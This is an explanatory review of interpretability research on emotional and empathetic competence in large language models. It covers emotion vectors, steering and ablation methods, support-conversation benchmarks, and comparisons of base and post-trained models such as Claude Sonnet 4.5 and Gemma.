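# Where emotional and empathetic competence resides in large language models

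## Emotional competence and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time. Developers train it on a very large amount of human writing, then train it further to act as an assistant. People now write to these assistants about bereavements, break-ups and bad days at work, and the replies often read as kind. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the model when it writes such a reply. They record the numbers the model computes, look for patterns that accompany sadness or warmth in the text, and then alter those numbers to see whether the text changes.

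### Four abilities, none of them feeling

"Emotional competence" covers several abilities, including *recognising* emotions and *inferring* them. Recognising an emotion means labelling a feeling that the wording displays, as in "I'm heartbroken". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user whose dog had died that morning after fourteen years together, and who did not know what to do with the dog's things. A system that can only recognise emotions might make little of the message, because it contains no emotion word. The system has to infer the sadness from the situation.

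*Expressing* an emotion means producing text with a certain tone, which a model can do without responding to anyone, as when it writes a disgusted restaurant review. An *empathic reply* must also fit the other person. Psychologists usually divide empathy into a cognitive part (working out another's state) and an affective part (responding to it with feeling). *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. With a model, the only evidence for either part is the text. A model could be strong at one of the four abilities and weak at another, so a finding about tone does not necessarily apply to empathy.

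None of the experiments measures whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of a human under the influence of an emotion, and they add that such patterns do not imply subjective experience. Jisun likewise limits every claim to empathy expressed in text.

It seems fairly certain that large language models have some emotional competence to locate. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark from three universities and the healthcare company Hippocratic AI, compared people and models on 300 emotional-support conversations. For each conversation, 16 models and three of 12 people wrote the supporter's next message. Raters who did not know the source of a reply then compared replies in pairs. They preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of human–model comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties.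 Excluding ties, models won about 57% of the time.

This is weaker than "models are better at support than people". Much depends on which people: by the LLM judges' count, the replies that came with the original conversations won only 11% of their comparisons, fewer than any model's, while the benchmark's best human entry won 53%. On 20 conversations in which the seeker was angry or resisted help, leading models only drew level with the average human. Models also leaned on a narrow set of moves, chiefly reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, where people varied their approach more. *EmoHarbor*, a benchmark that simulates 100 users with different personalities and situations, points the same way: its 20 models wrote empathetic replies well but consistently failed to tailor them to the individual. And the raters in *HEART* were reading transcripts. They were not the ones in distress,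 so their preferences show how empathic a reply sounds, which may not be how much it helps. (Hippocratic AI's own model came second on the leaderboard, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking, though less about the overall human–model comparison.)

### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that recurs throughout this research, the list has 4,096 entries. The list then passes through a stack of *layers*, 32 of them in this model. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. Writing $h_{\ell,t}$ for the list at layer $\ell$ and token $t$,

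$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + f_\ell(h_{\ell,1}, \dots, h_{\ell,t}).$$

The running total is called the *residual stream*. The function $f_\ell$ takes in earlier tokens as well as the current one through a mechanism called attention, so the numbers at the end of the message about the dog can depend on the word "dog" near its start. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list of numbers into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

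The *weights* are the numbers inside the functions $f_\ell$. Training sets them, and they stay fixed when the model is used. An *activation* is the list of numbers $h_{\ell,t}$, which depends on the weights and the text so far. It exists only while the model is processing that text.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of mostly human writing, which produces a *base model*. If asked a question, a base model may continue with three more questions, because lists of questions also appear in text. *Post-training* then teaches it to answer as a particular character, the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest why emotion might matter at both stages. In pretraining, a model can more easily predict what a frustrated customer will write next if it represents the frustration. In post-training, developers cannot specify the assistant's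 behaviour for every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people.

### Four meanings of "resides"

One model could receive the user's message about the dog in two separate runs, each with a different developer instruction placed before it. In the first run, the instruction tells the model to be a terse warehouse clerk, and it answers that usable items can go to a shelter and the rest in the bin. In the second, the instruction describes an old friend, and the model answers that it is sorry, that fourteen years is a long time, and that the bowl and the lead can stay where they are for now.

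These replies are made up, but *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect. Putting a one-line description of a persona before a request for support led to large changes in the replies' scores on EPITOME, which rates supportive messages on three components of empathy.

So where did the warmth of the second reply reside?

The *training text* was the same for both runs, so it cannot account for the difference between the two replies. It may well be the source of the ability, but the model does not look anything up in it while answering. The *weights* were also the same, and they contain whatever enables the model to write either reply, the clerk's or the friend's. The *activations* differed. From the point where the two instructions diverge, the residual stream held different numbers in each run, and the model computed each reply from them.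 The developer changed the *context*, meaning all the text that precedes the reply, and in the everyday sense this caused the difference. But a dozen words about an old friend contain no directions for consoling anybody, and a model with random weights would answer them with gibberish.

The claims that empathy is in the prompt and that it is in the weights can therefore both be true. The weights make the model able to write a warm reply at all, while the prompt explains why one reply came out warm and the other did not. A good deal of the disagreement about where such abilities reside seems to come from confusing the two explanations.

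Activations are useful to researchers because they carry the combined effect of weights and context, and software can overwrite them partway through a run. Researchers can therefore compare runs with the same weights and prompt but different activations, which ordinary use of a model never allows.

### Reading and changing activations

Most of these experiments assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a property such as sentiment corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Moving forward or backward along that direction increases or decreases the property. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave early evidence that one direction mostly captures positive and negative sentiment in several small models. But a single direction may miss part of how models represent sentiment, a concern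 that motivates *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026).

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract averages. A researcher collects a set $P$ of texts that have the property and a set $N$ that lack it, runs the model on all of them, records the activation $h(x)$ at one layer for each text $x$, and computes

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x).$$

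Suppose that activations had two entries instead of 4,096, that warm replies averaged $(3,1)$ and that flat replies averaged $(1,1)$. Subtracting the flat average from the warm one gives the direction $v = (2,0)$. This method is crude, but it compares well with more complex ones. Tigges and colleagues found that, in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of means and the direction from a trained classifier had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

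To read the property from a new activation, the researcher *projects* it onto the direction:

$$p = h \cdot \hat{v}, \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $\hat{v} = (1,0)$, so the activation $h = (1.5, 2)$ has projection 1.5. The average projection is 3 for warm replies and 1 for flat replies. A *probe* can be as simple as this projection and a cut-off. With the cut-off at 2, halfway between the two averages, the probe classifies this activation as flat.

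*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction while the model is generating text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ the activation becomes $(2.5, 2)$, which is on the warm side of the cut-off. Its second entry, which might encode the topic, is unchanged. The later layers then process the altered activation as they would any other.

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and its units vary from study to study. If the example had used the unit vector $\hat{v}$ instead of $v$, the same $\alpha = 0.5$ would have moved the activation only to $(2,2)$. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) uses a unit vector, with strengths of up to 20. Ha and colleagues add the raw difference of means, with strengths of up to 2. Sofroniew and colleagues measure strength relative to the typical length of the activations at that layer, so 0.5 is a large change. Some researchers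 steer at one layer and others at all of them, which also changes the effect. Readers therefore can't tell from strengths of 2 in one paper and 20 in another which model was steered harder.

*Ablation* removes the component along the direction altogether:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}.$$

The example becomes $(0,2)$. Flat replies averaged 1 on this scale, so setting the value to 0 goes further than making the reply flat. Ordinary text may never produce a value of 0 here, and damage after ablation can partly reflect how unusual that value is. Researchers can instead replace the value with its average over a dataset, which would give $(2,2)$ if the dataset had equal numbers of warm and flat replies.

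Subtracting averages picks up everything that differs between the two sets, including differences we don't want. If the warm replies in the example were also longer, and the second entry tracked length, their average might be $(3,2)$ and the direction $(2,1)$. Steering with it would make replies both warmer and longer, and a rater who likes long replies would mistakenly credit the warmth. A real model's vector has thousands of entries, so nobody can spot the length component by looking at it.

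### Four claims of different strength

Experiments with these tools support claims of quite different strength, and papers do not always distinguish them. Jisun does so unusually carefully, and the distinctions here largely follow that paper.

The weakest claim is that a property is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. Cadile reports a probe that perfectly separated empathic from non-empathic text on 30 held-out examples. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random empathic text scores above a random non-empathic one, was 1.00. Cadile also tested 100 random directions, which averaged 0.50, the level expected by chance. But the top 5% of them scored above roughly 0.86, so a random direction can score high on a test this small. Even a flawless probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads, and removing that information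 might not change the model's behavior.

Steering tests whether a direction is *sufficient to change the output*. Tigges and colleagues gave a model the start of a glowing film review, added increasingly negative multiples of their sentiment direction, and got increasingly negative continuations that stayed mostly coherent. Any large enough change to the activations alters the text somehow, so Jisun requires a direction to move the intended score more than a random direction does, and more than it moves the score for the other component of empathy. Steering can also work by taking activations outside their normal range, a concern Tigges and colleagues raise about their own result. In that case, it shows a way to influence the model but not how the model ordinarily works.

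Ablation tests whether the direction is *necessary for the output*. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction, a model classifying film reviews lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. On a two-way choice, a model that started with a perfect score would fall from 100% to 62%. The remaining accuracy suggests that some of the information is also carried outside that direction. A direction can also be necessary without being sufficient. In one model, Jisun found that removing a direction lowered a score for cognitive empathy, while adding the same direction had no measurable effect.

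Steering can change a classifier's score without human readers noticing a difference, so its effect also has to be tested on people. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people who read text steered towards six emotions. On a scale from 0 to 7, perceived disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, and fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. Joy, anger and sadness rose less, and surprise did not rise.

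That is good evidence about expressing emotion, but the evidence from human raters on empathic replies is weaker. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) reports that raters preferred replies steered at selected points in the network to replies from a prompted model, but each condition had only 10 to 46 ratings. Jisun's panel of six volunteers could not reliably pick the warmer reply even in pairs written to differ in warmth. They chose the intended one 23 times out of 42, so their judgments of the steered replies are inconclusive.

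## Whether the competence is learned from human text

The usual explanation for a language model's emotional competence is that the model learned it from people's writing. Sofroniew and colleagues support this explanation by arguing that representing people's feelings helps a model predict what they write, so training builds these representations, and the assistant later reuses them.

This argument is plausible, but any of its steps could be false. Information about feelings might improve prediction too little to matter. Even if it helps, the model might rely on something simpler, such as which words tend to occur together. Or the base model might represent emotions well, while the assistant's warmth comes from another source, such as sample replies that developers supply during post-training.

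### What prediction rewards

During pretraining, the penalty for each token is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that half the reviewers on a shopping site are pleased and half are not, and that the next word in a review is either "love" or "regret". Pleased reviewers write "love" 90% of the time, displeased ones 10% of the time. A model that ignores mood can do no better than 50% for each word, which costs it 1 bit. If the model has worked out the mood from earlier sentences, its average penalty is

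$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

Representing mood therefore lowers the model's loss by about half a bit wherever mood affects the choice of word in this way. It would not lower the loss on a railway timetable, so how strongly training rewards a representation of emotion depends on the text.

The best-known early example is OpenAI's "sentiment neuron". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processed text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and kept a running summary of 4,096 numbers, called units. It was trained only to predict the next byte, without labels showing which reviews were positive.

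After training, one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A simple cut-off on this unit's value classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The researchers needed labelled reviews to find the unit and set the cut-off, but the unit had formed without labels. When they fixed its value at +1, the network wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the complaints still contained a cheerful sentence, possibly because the corpus had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

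Other researchers at the time trained their networks on more direct signals of emotion. *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations* (2017) describes a network that learned to predict which emoji a tweet had originally contained, as preparation for detecting emotion. Unlike the sentiment neuron, this work doesn't show what plain text prediction can do, because emoji are close to being emotion labels.

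Product reviews are a favourable case for learning sentiment from text, though, because their main purpose is to give an opinion. Radford and colleagues suggest that sentiment helped prediction because it matters so much in reviews, but they call it an open question why the network represented it almost entirely in one unit. Placing a review on a scale from positive to negative also requires much less than telling grief from guilt, or knowing what to say to someone whose dog has died.

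### When emotion becomes steerable

If pretraining builds these representations, researchers should be able to watch them form. She, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* with CrystalCoder, an open model with about 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They used checkpoints, copies of the model saved every 15,000 steps of pretraining.

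At each checkpoint they looked for directions for six emotions: anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. They had ChatGPT write 1,500 short scenarios, such as a friend's unexpected compliment or a stranger who cuts in line. They paired each scenario for the target emotion with one for a different emotion, asked the model how intense the emotion was, and recorded the activation at the last token for each. The direction was the line along which the differences between paired activations varied most (the first principal component). This method differs from subtracting averages but often gives a similar result. They then added the direction to the top ten layers while the model wrote a reply, and ChatGPT rated the intensity of the emotion in the reply.

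Adding the anger direction had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the effect rose sharply. The anger directions looked like noise before 48% of training and lined up well with the activations in the higher layers after 68%. Fear also became steerable fairly early. The effects for surprise, disgust and sadness appeared later and were weaker, and the results for them were still inconclusive at the end of training. The directions also strengthened during the training of a second open model, Amber.

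CrystalCoder could express anger in response to a prompt well before steering could produce it, so the order in which steering began to work, with anger first and sadness last, does not show the order in which the model learned these emotions. The model must have known about anger before 68%, when a single direction that researchers could use to steer it appeared. The researchers also steered the model towards correct answers on reasoning and reading tests, and this too helped only late in training. Quite possibly the model's activations become better organised in general, including those for emotion.

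The measurements also don't isolate the effects of pretraining. The raw checkpoints could not hold a conversation, so the researchers finetuned each one on a small amount of dialogue before steering it. But every checkpoint had the same finetuning, so finetuning alone can't explain why only the later ones responded to steering.

The ratings are a bigger worry. ChatGPT did all the scoring, and each rating request included a steered reply from the final, fully finetuned model as the example of a 10 out of 10. A checkpoint may have scored low partly because it expressed anger differently from the final model. The researchers acknowledge that such judgments make it hard to say exactly when an emotion becomes steerable.

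The study supports the claim that usable emotion directions form during pretraining, but it provides much less evidence about which text they form from. The training data might explain the order of the emotions, since anger is common on the internet. But the researchers did not count how often each emotion occurs in CrystalCoder's training text, and they leave the effect of different corpora to future work.

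### Before and after post-training

To examine whether the assistant reuses what the model learned in pretraining, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same prompts, some of them neutral questions and others emotionally charged. For each prompt, they took the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins, and measured its cosine similarity to emotion vectors they had computed from stories about 171 emotions.

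The base and finished models' readings correlated at $r = 0.83$ on neutral prompts and $r = 0.67$ on challenging ones, so emotions that were relatively active in the base model tended to be relatively active in the finished model too. On challenging prompts, where empathy matters most, the base model's readings account for a little under half of the variation in the finished model's ($0.67^2 \approx 0.45$).

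Post-training moved the readings towards sombre, quiet emotions. "Brooding" rose most, from −0.014 to 0.027 on average, followed by "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable". "Spiteful" fell most, followed by "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic". Post-training lowered both valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Because "spiteful" and "exuberant" both fell, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training pushed the assistant away from both defensive hostility and gushing agreement.

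They also worked out how far each emotion's reading had shifted, separately for the neutral and the challenging prompts. The two sets of shifts correlated at $r = 0.90$. A simple model shows what a figure this high might mean. If post-training added the same vector $c$ to the activation at that colon whatever the prompt, the projection onto emotion direction $\hat{v}_e$ would change by

$$(h + c)\cdot\hat{v}_e - h\cdot\hat{v}_e = c\cdot\hat{v}_e,$$

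which does not depend on $h$ at all, and the correlation would be 1. So 0.90 looks like a mostly fixed change of tone, which applies to a factual question about as much as to a cry for help. (The measure was cosine similarity, not projection, so this is only approximate.) Some of the shift may not even be emotional. The colon before a reply becomes a very familiar position during post-training, and the activation there could change for all sorts of reasons.

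For empathy, the base model's readings are more informative than the changes after post-training. "Empathetic" already had the highest average reading on the published list in the base model, at 0.035, and it stayed at the top when post-training raised it to 0.050. "Sympathetic" and "compassionate" were also high in both models. The prompts featured many people in difficulty, which must account for part of these high readings, but the base model was responding to those people too.

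The replies fit the same pattern. In one prompt, a user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because the assistant was the first presence that really listened, and asked not to be told to spend less time with it. Both models pushed back, but the finished model was blunter and less flattering. The base model said it was honoured by the user's trust, then raised a concern about isolation, said it could not replace human relationships, and offered to help while keeping their "special connection". The finished model said it was concerned and called the user's withdrawal from family and most other people a warning sign. The readings for "empathetic" and "loving" were high in both models, while those for "weary" and "gloomy" rose after post-training.

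If the base model can write that reply, the ability to write it can hardly come from post-training. But there are two complications.

Sofroniew's team measured both models with vectors taken from the finished one. If the base model represents sadness along a slightly different direction, its sadness reading will be too low, and some of the apparent increase will be measurement error. The team acknowledges assuming that the vectors keep their meaning, and has some evidence that they do. It asked each model to choose between activities, and steered with the vectors while the model read some of the descriptions. In the finished model, vectors associated with popular activities made activities more popular when added, and those associated with unpopular activities made them less popular ($r = 0.85$). The result was almost the same in the base model ($r = 0.87$), so the vectors are unlikely to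 mean something quite different there. There could still be emotion representations that exist in only one of the two models, which this method would miss.

The other complication is that the base model's pretraining text very probably included writing about AI assistants, and perhaps writing by them. When a user asked the base model how it felt about being retired, it described itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", which it would not have learned from ordinary novels and forum posts. Some of the assistant's manner could therefore have entered before post-training began. Comparing the base model with the finished one separates the two stages of training without separating the effects of human text from those of assistant text.

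### Distress in Gemma

Post-training may also change other models in a different direction from Claude. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied models that produce text resembling distress. They gave nine models puzzles and questions and rejected every answer for up to eight turns. Many of the puzzles had no solution. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated each reply from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration, despair and self-deprecation.

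In the eight-turn version with impossible number puzzles, more than 70% of runs with the open model Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. One Gemma reply that scored 6 apologised for its "absolutely abysmal performance", and replies that scored 10 broke down into capital letters and strings of emoji.

Gemma's distressed replies might come from an unusual amount of anguished text in its pretraining data or from something in Google's post-training. To find out, the researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute's OLMo. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers had each model continue a partly written reply. The openings came from 20 of Gemma's distressed replies, cut off either after 20 tokens or at the first emotional expression. Claude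 reworded them so that the style would be unfamiliar to all the models.

The base models behaved similarly. On number puzzles, none of them averaged above 1.5. On the text questions, the averages ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo, and OLMo had the most continuations that scored 5 or higher (14%, against 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen). Post-training affected the families differently. From the neutral openings, Gemma's rate of highly frustrated continuations rose from 2% in the base model to 6% after post-training, while post-trained Qwen and OLMo produced none. The 6% is far lower than the 70% reported above because here the model wrote a single continuation, without a user repeatedly rejecting its work.

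The researchers reduced the distress by training Gemma to prefer its own calm replies. To get these replies, they added reassurance to the prompts, telling Gemma, for example, that it was naturally calm and did not take criticism personally. In three-turn conversations, this lowered the average score from 4.3 to 2. They kept only the calmest replies, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and paired these replies with 280 frustrated replies to the same questions. They then finetuned Gemma on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, although the training pairs contained only number puzzles.

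Gemma's score on EmoBench, which tests understanding emotions and applying that understanding, did not fall after the finetuning. So Gemma could write calm replies beforehand and could still handle emotional questions afterwards. The finetuning mostly changed which kind of reply it gave by default. This is consistent with the idea that pretraining supplies a wide range of emotional behaviour and post-training determines which part of that range the assistant usually shows.

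The finetuned model also kept some of its earlier behavior. When Soligo and colleagues had it continue a reply that was already frantic, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or higher, which is close to the rate for base Gemma. In human writing, a meltdown usually continues from one sentence to the next, and a model that learned from such writing may keep predicting that pattern whatever its default manner.

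Two results suggest that the finetuning changed more than Gemma's choice of words, and so did not just teach the model to hide its frustration. First, emotion-related signals in the middle layers also fell, even when the model read highly frustrated text. Second, training only the layers from 40 onwards did little to reduce the distress, whereas training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them.

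Nobody outside Google can say what in Gemma's post-training amplified the distress, because neither the data nor the intermediate checkpoints are public. The researchers also tried their fix on only one model. Finetuning on example replies alone, using 650 calm conversations mixed with ordinary training data, left the frustration as high as before. The effect of post-training on emotional behaviour therefore depends on the method as well as the text.

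### A corpus without emotional writing

All these comparisons track how a model changes during training, so they can show when emotional competence appears. To show that it comes from human emotional writing, researchers would have to change that writing in the training data.

Post-training makes this harder to settle because it also uses human material. People write some of the sample replies, and people's preferences between replies help decide which ones training reinforces. Raters who prefer comforting replies thereby teach the model to comfort. So even if all of an assistant's warmth came from post-training, it could still have come from people through their ratings.

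Developers could test whether the competence is learned from human text by training one model on a full pretraining corpus and another on the same corpus with all emotional writing removed, then giving both the same post-training. If the model trained on the filtered corpus still recognises grief and answers it kindly, post-training is enough by itself. If it answers in a kind tone but misjudges what people feel, the tone comes from post-training and the understanding from the removed text. If it neither recognises grief nor answers it kindly, the result is about the strongest possible support for the argument from text prediction.

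It is hard to decide what to remove. Deleting every sentence with an emotion word would leave in the message about the dog, which contains none. Deleting every passage in which somebody's feelings affect what happens would remove most fiction, most letters and much history. A model trained on the remaining text would know little about people in general, so its failures might have nothing to do with emotion. To check this, researchers would have to train a third model with an equal amount of unemotional text about people removed, and there may not be enough such text.

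No published study seems to have filtered emotional writing out of a language model's pretraining text or added more of it. Sofroniew and colleagues propose something similar, a corpus that favours examples of healthy emotional regulation, but they have not tested it. Such an experiment should be feasible, at least with small models. Soligo and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues in which filtering the training data reduced the unwanted behaviour that models pick up from fiction about misaligned AI.

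The closest experiments kept the training text the same but gave emotional words more weight. Some language models learn by filling in blanks, and *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), a thesis, reviews attempts to put more of the blanks on emotion words. In one attempt, by Sosea and colleagues, this made the models better at classifying emotions. Whether it would improve empathic replies is unknown.

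The sentiment-neuron paper by Radford and colleagues also incidentally compares two kinds of training text. It tests a network trained only on product reviews against an earlier one trained only on books, among which romance and fantasy were the two most common genres. The network trained on reviews was better at judging the sentiment of film reviews (86.9% correct against 79.5%) and product reviews (91.4% against 83.1%), but slightly worse on a more general test of opinion in text (88.5% against 89.3%). Romance novels contain plenty of emotion, so the amount of emotion in a corpus may matter less than whether it resembles the emotion in the test. However, the two networks also differed in design and training task, and any of these differences could have produced the gap.

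## How emotion concepts are represented

A model's information about a user's grief must take some form in its activations. Sofroniew and colleagues describe that form in the most detail. They used emotion vectors to compare the base and finished versions of Claude. How informative such comparisons are depends on how the team made the vectors and on whether other researchers get similar ones from other models.

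### From stories to vectors

The team began with 171 emotion words. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories for each combination of emotion and topic. There were 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories.

They then ran the model on the stories and recorded the residual stream at each layer. Within each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. Averaging again over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$ gives $\bar h_e$, and the emotion vector is its difference from the average over all emotions:

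$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}.$$

The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the topics contribute about equally to each average and the subtraction cancels them. It also cancels whatever all the stories have in common, such as being short fiction in Claude's style.

The vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the directions along which its activations varied most, keeping enough of them to account for 50% of the variance. They then removed these directions from every emotion vector. Skipping this step made the readings noisier from token to token but did not change the main findings.

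Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the method on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had the same Claude model write 205,200 new ones from the published prompt. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none contained the emotion's name. But because Claude wrote all the stories, the vectors, strictly speaking, represent emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction.

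### Checking what the vectors respond to

A vector computed from stories about guilt might track something else those stories share. To check, Sofroniew's team ran the model on a large collection of web documents and chat logs and looked at the passages that activated each vector most strongly. These passages illustrated the emotion that the vector was meant to represent.

Hollowell ran a similar check on 47,274 documents and found that individual tokens are harder to interpret than passages. At least 52% of the vectors responded most strongly to a token with no conceptual content of its own. Even in documents that contained the emotion's name, the response peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. The token with the strongest response is therefore a poor guide to what a vector means, though this also suggests the vectors do more than detect a keyword. Tigges and colleagues found that models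 summarise sentiment at punctuation marks and names, which may explain some of the unexpected peaks.

Absolute readings need similar caution. *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma 4 31B posted on Hugging Face, averaged the readings over 5,000 samples of general text and 5,000 chatbot conversations. In both sets, "reflective", "lonely" and "desperate" had the highest averages. Few requests to a chatbot are desperate, so the readings probably include a constant offset, and comparing readings between two texts is safer than interpreting one reading alone.

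Another check is which words a vector makes more likely. Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied the emotion vectors by the matrix that normally turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token, a technique known as the logit lens. The "sad" vector raised the scores of "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "guilty" vector raised those of "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". The results were less clean in Gemma 2, where the "angry" vector raised the scores of several forms of "anger" and "rage", but the top tokens for "loving" included "goofy" and a fragment of a word like "delicate".

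The last check used 12 user messages, each written to evoke an emotion without naming it. The message about the dog was meant to evoke sadness. In the message for desperation, the user had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. In the one for guilt, the user had gone to a party and forgotten their mother's birthday. At the colon before the reply, the readings were generally high for each message's intended emotion. But some messages strongly hint at the emotion. The guilty user writes "I feel terrible", and the angry user, whose coworker took credit for their project, writes "I want to scream".

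### Clusters, valence and arousal

Among the 171 vectors, those for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, point in similar directions, while those for joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. When an algorithm sorted the vectors into ten groups, one group held joy, excitement and elation, another held sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third held anger, hostility and frustration.

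The boundaries between such groups are not very stable. Hollowell ran the same algorithm on Gemma's vectors from 50 random starting points and compared the results. The average agreement was 0.69, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. The groups for joy, anger and fear were fairly consistent and resembled Claude's, but words such as "infatuated" and "bored" moved between groups.

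Principal component analysis gives a more continuous picture. It finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most after that, and so on. In Claude, the first component accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene, reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. (Hollowell notes that the axis labels in Anthropic's own figures give 27% and 14%.)

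The first two components look like valence and arousal. The team compared them with people's ratings of emotion words from a 1977 study by the psychologists Russell and Mehrabian. Across the 45 emotions that appear in both studies, the first component correlated with human valence ratings at $r = 0.81$ and the second with arousal ratings at $r = 0.66$. Psychologists call a layout of emotions around these two axes the affective circumplex.

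The two components together explain only 41% of the variance, so most of the variation among emotion vectors lies outside the circumplex. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 45 emotions. When Hollowell resampled the emotions for Gemma, the 95% interval for the correlation was 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal.

### Replications in open models

Hollowell's results for base Gemma 2 were close to those for Claude, with components of 26.7% and 13.4% and correlations of 0.72 and 0.67. Since this is a base model, the layout cannot come from post-training.

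van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with only nine stories per emotion. They had each model write a set of stories and then ran both models on both sets, which separates the effect of the stories from the effect of the model reading them.

| Model | Writer of the stories | Valence, first component ($r$) | Arousal, second component ($r$) |
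|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The figures for the two small models are the best from any layer, which makes those models look better, and they use a different set of human ratings. Even so, valence appears in every row. The arousal result depends heavily on which model wrote the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories may vary more in intensity, but have not checked this.

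Other studies also fail to find arousal reliably. Hollowell does not count it as replicated, despite the 0.67, because it no longer matches the second component when the analysis includes only the 45 shared emotions, and it matches that component consistently only in the later layers. In *Gemotions*, the second component runs from stubborn and vindictive to serene and nostalgic, which the project calls "disposition".

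*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. The researchers computed vectors for 27 emotions from Reddit comments, using Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, and asked each model to rate the valence and arousal of the emotion words. In Llama, the first component correlated with the valence ratings at up to 0.89, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. A weighted combination of components reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. So information about arousal seems to be present but spread over several components, and a low correlation with the second component doesn't show that it is missing.

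The figures of 0.97 and 0.87 overstate the match with human ratings, because Sun and colleagues chose the weights to fit ratings of those same 27 emotions. In a more independent test, they projected the activation for each of 44,728 English words onto the two axes and compared the results with human ratings. The match was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the gap to context, which affects how intense a word is more than how pleasant it is.

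### Where the studies disagree

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, looked for 20 emotions in small models from five families and found no pair of opposites with a negative cosine similarity. The lowest value for happy and sad was 0.32. Jeong concludes that Anthropic's method does not transfer directly to small models.

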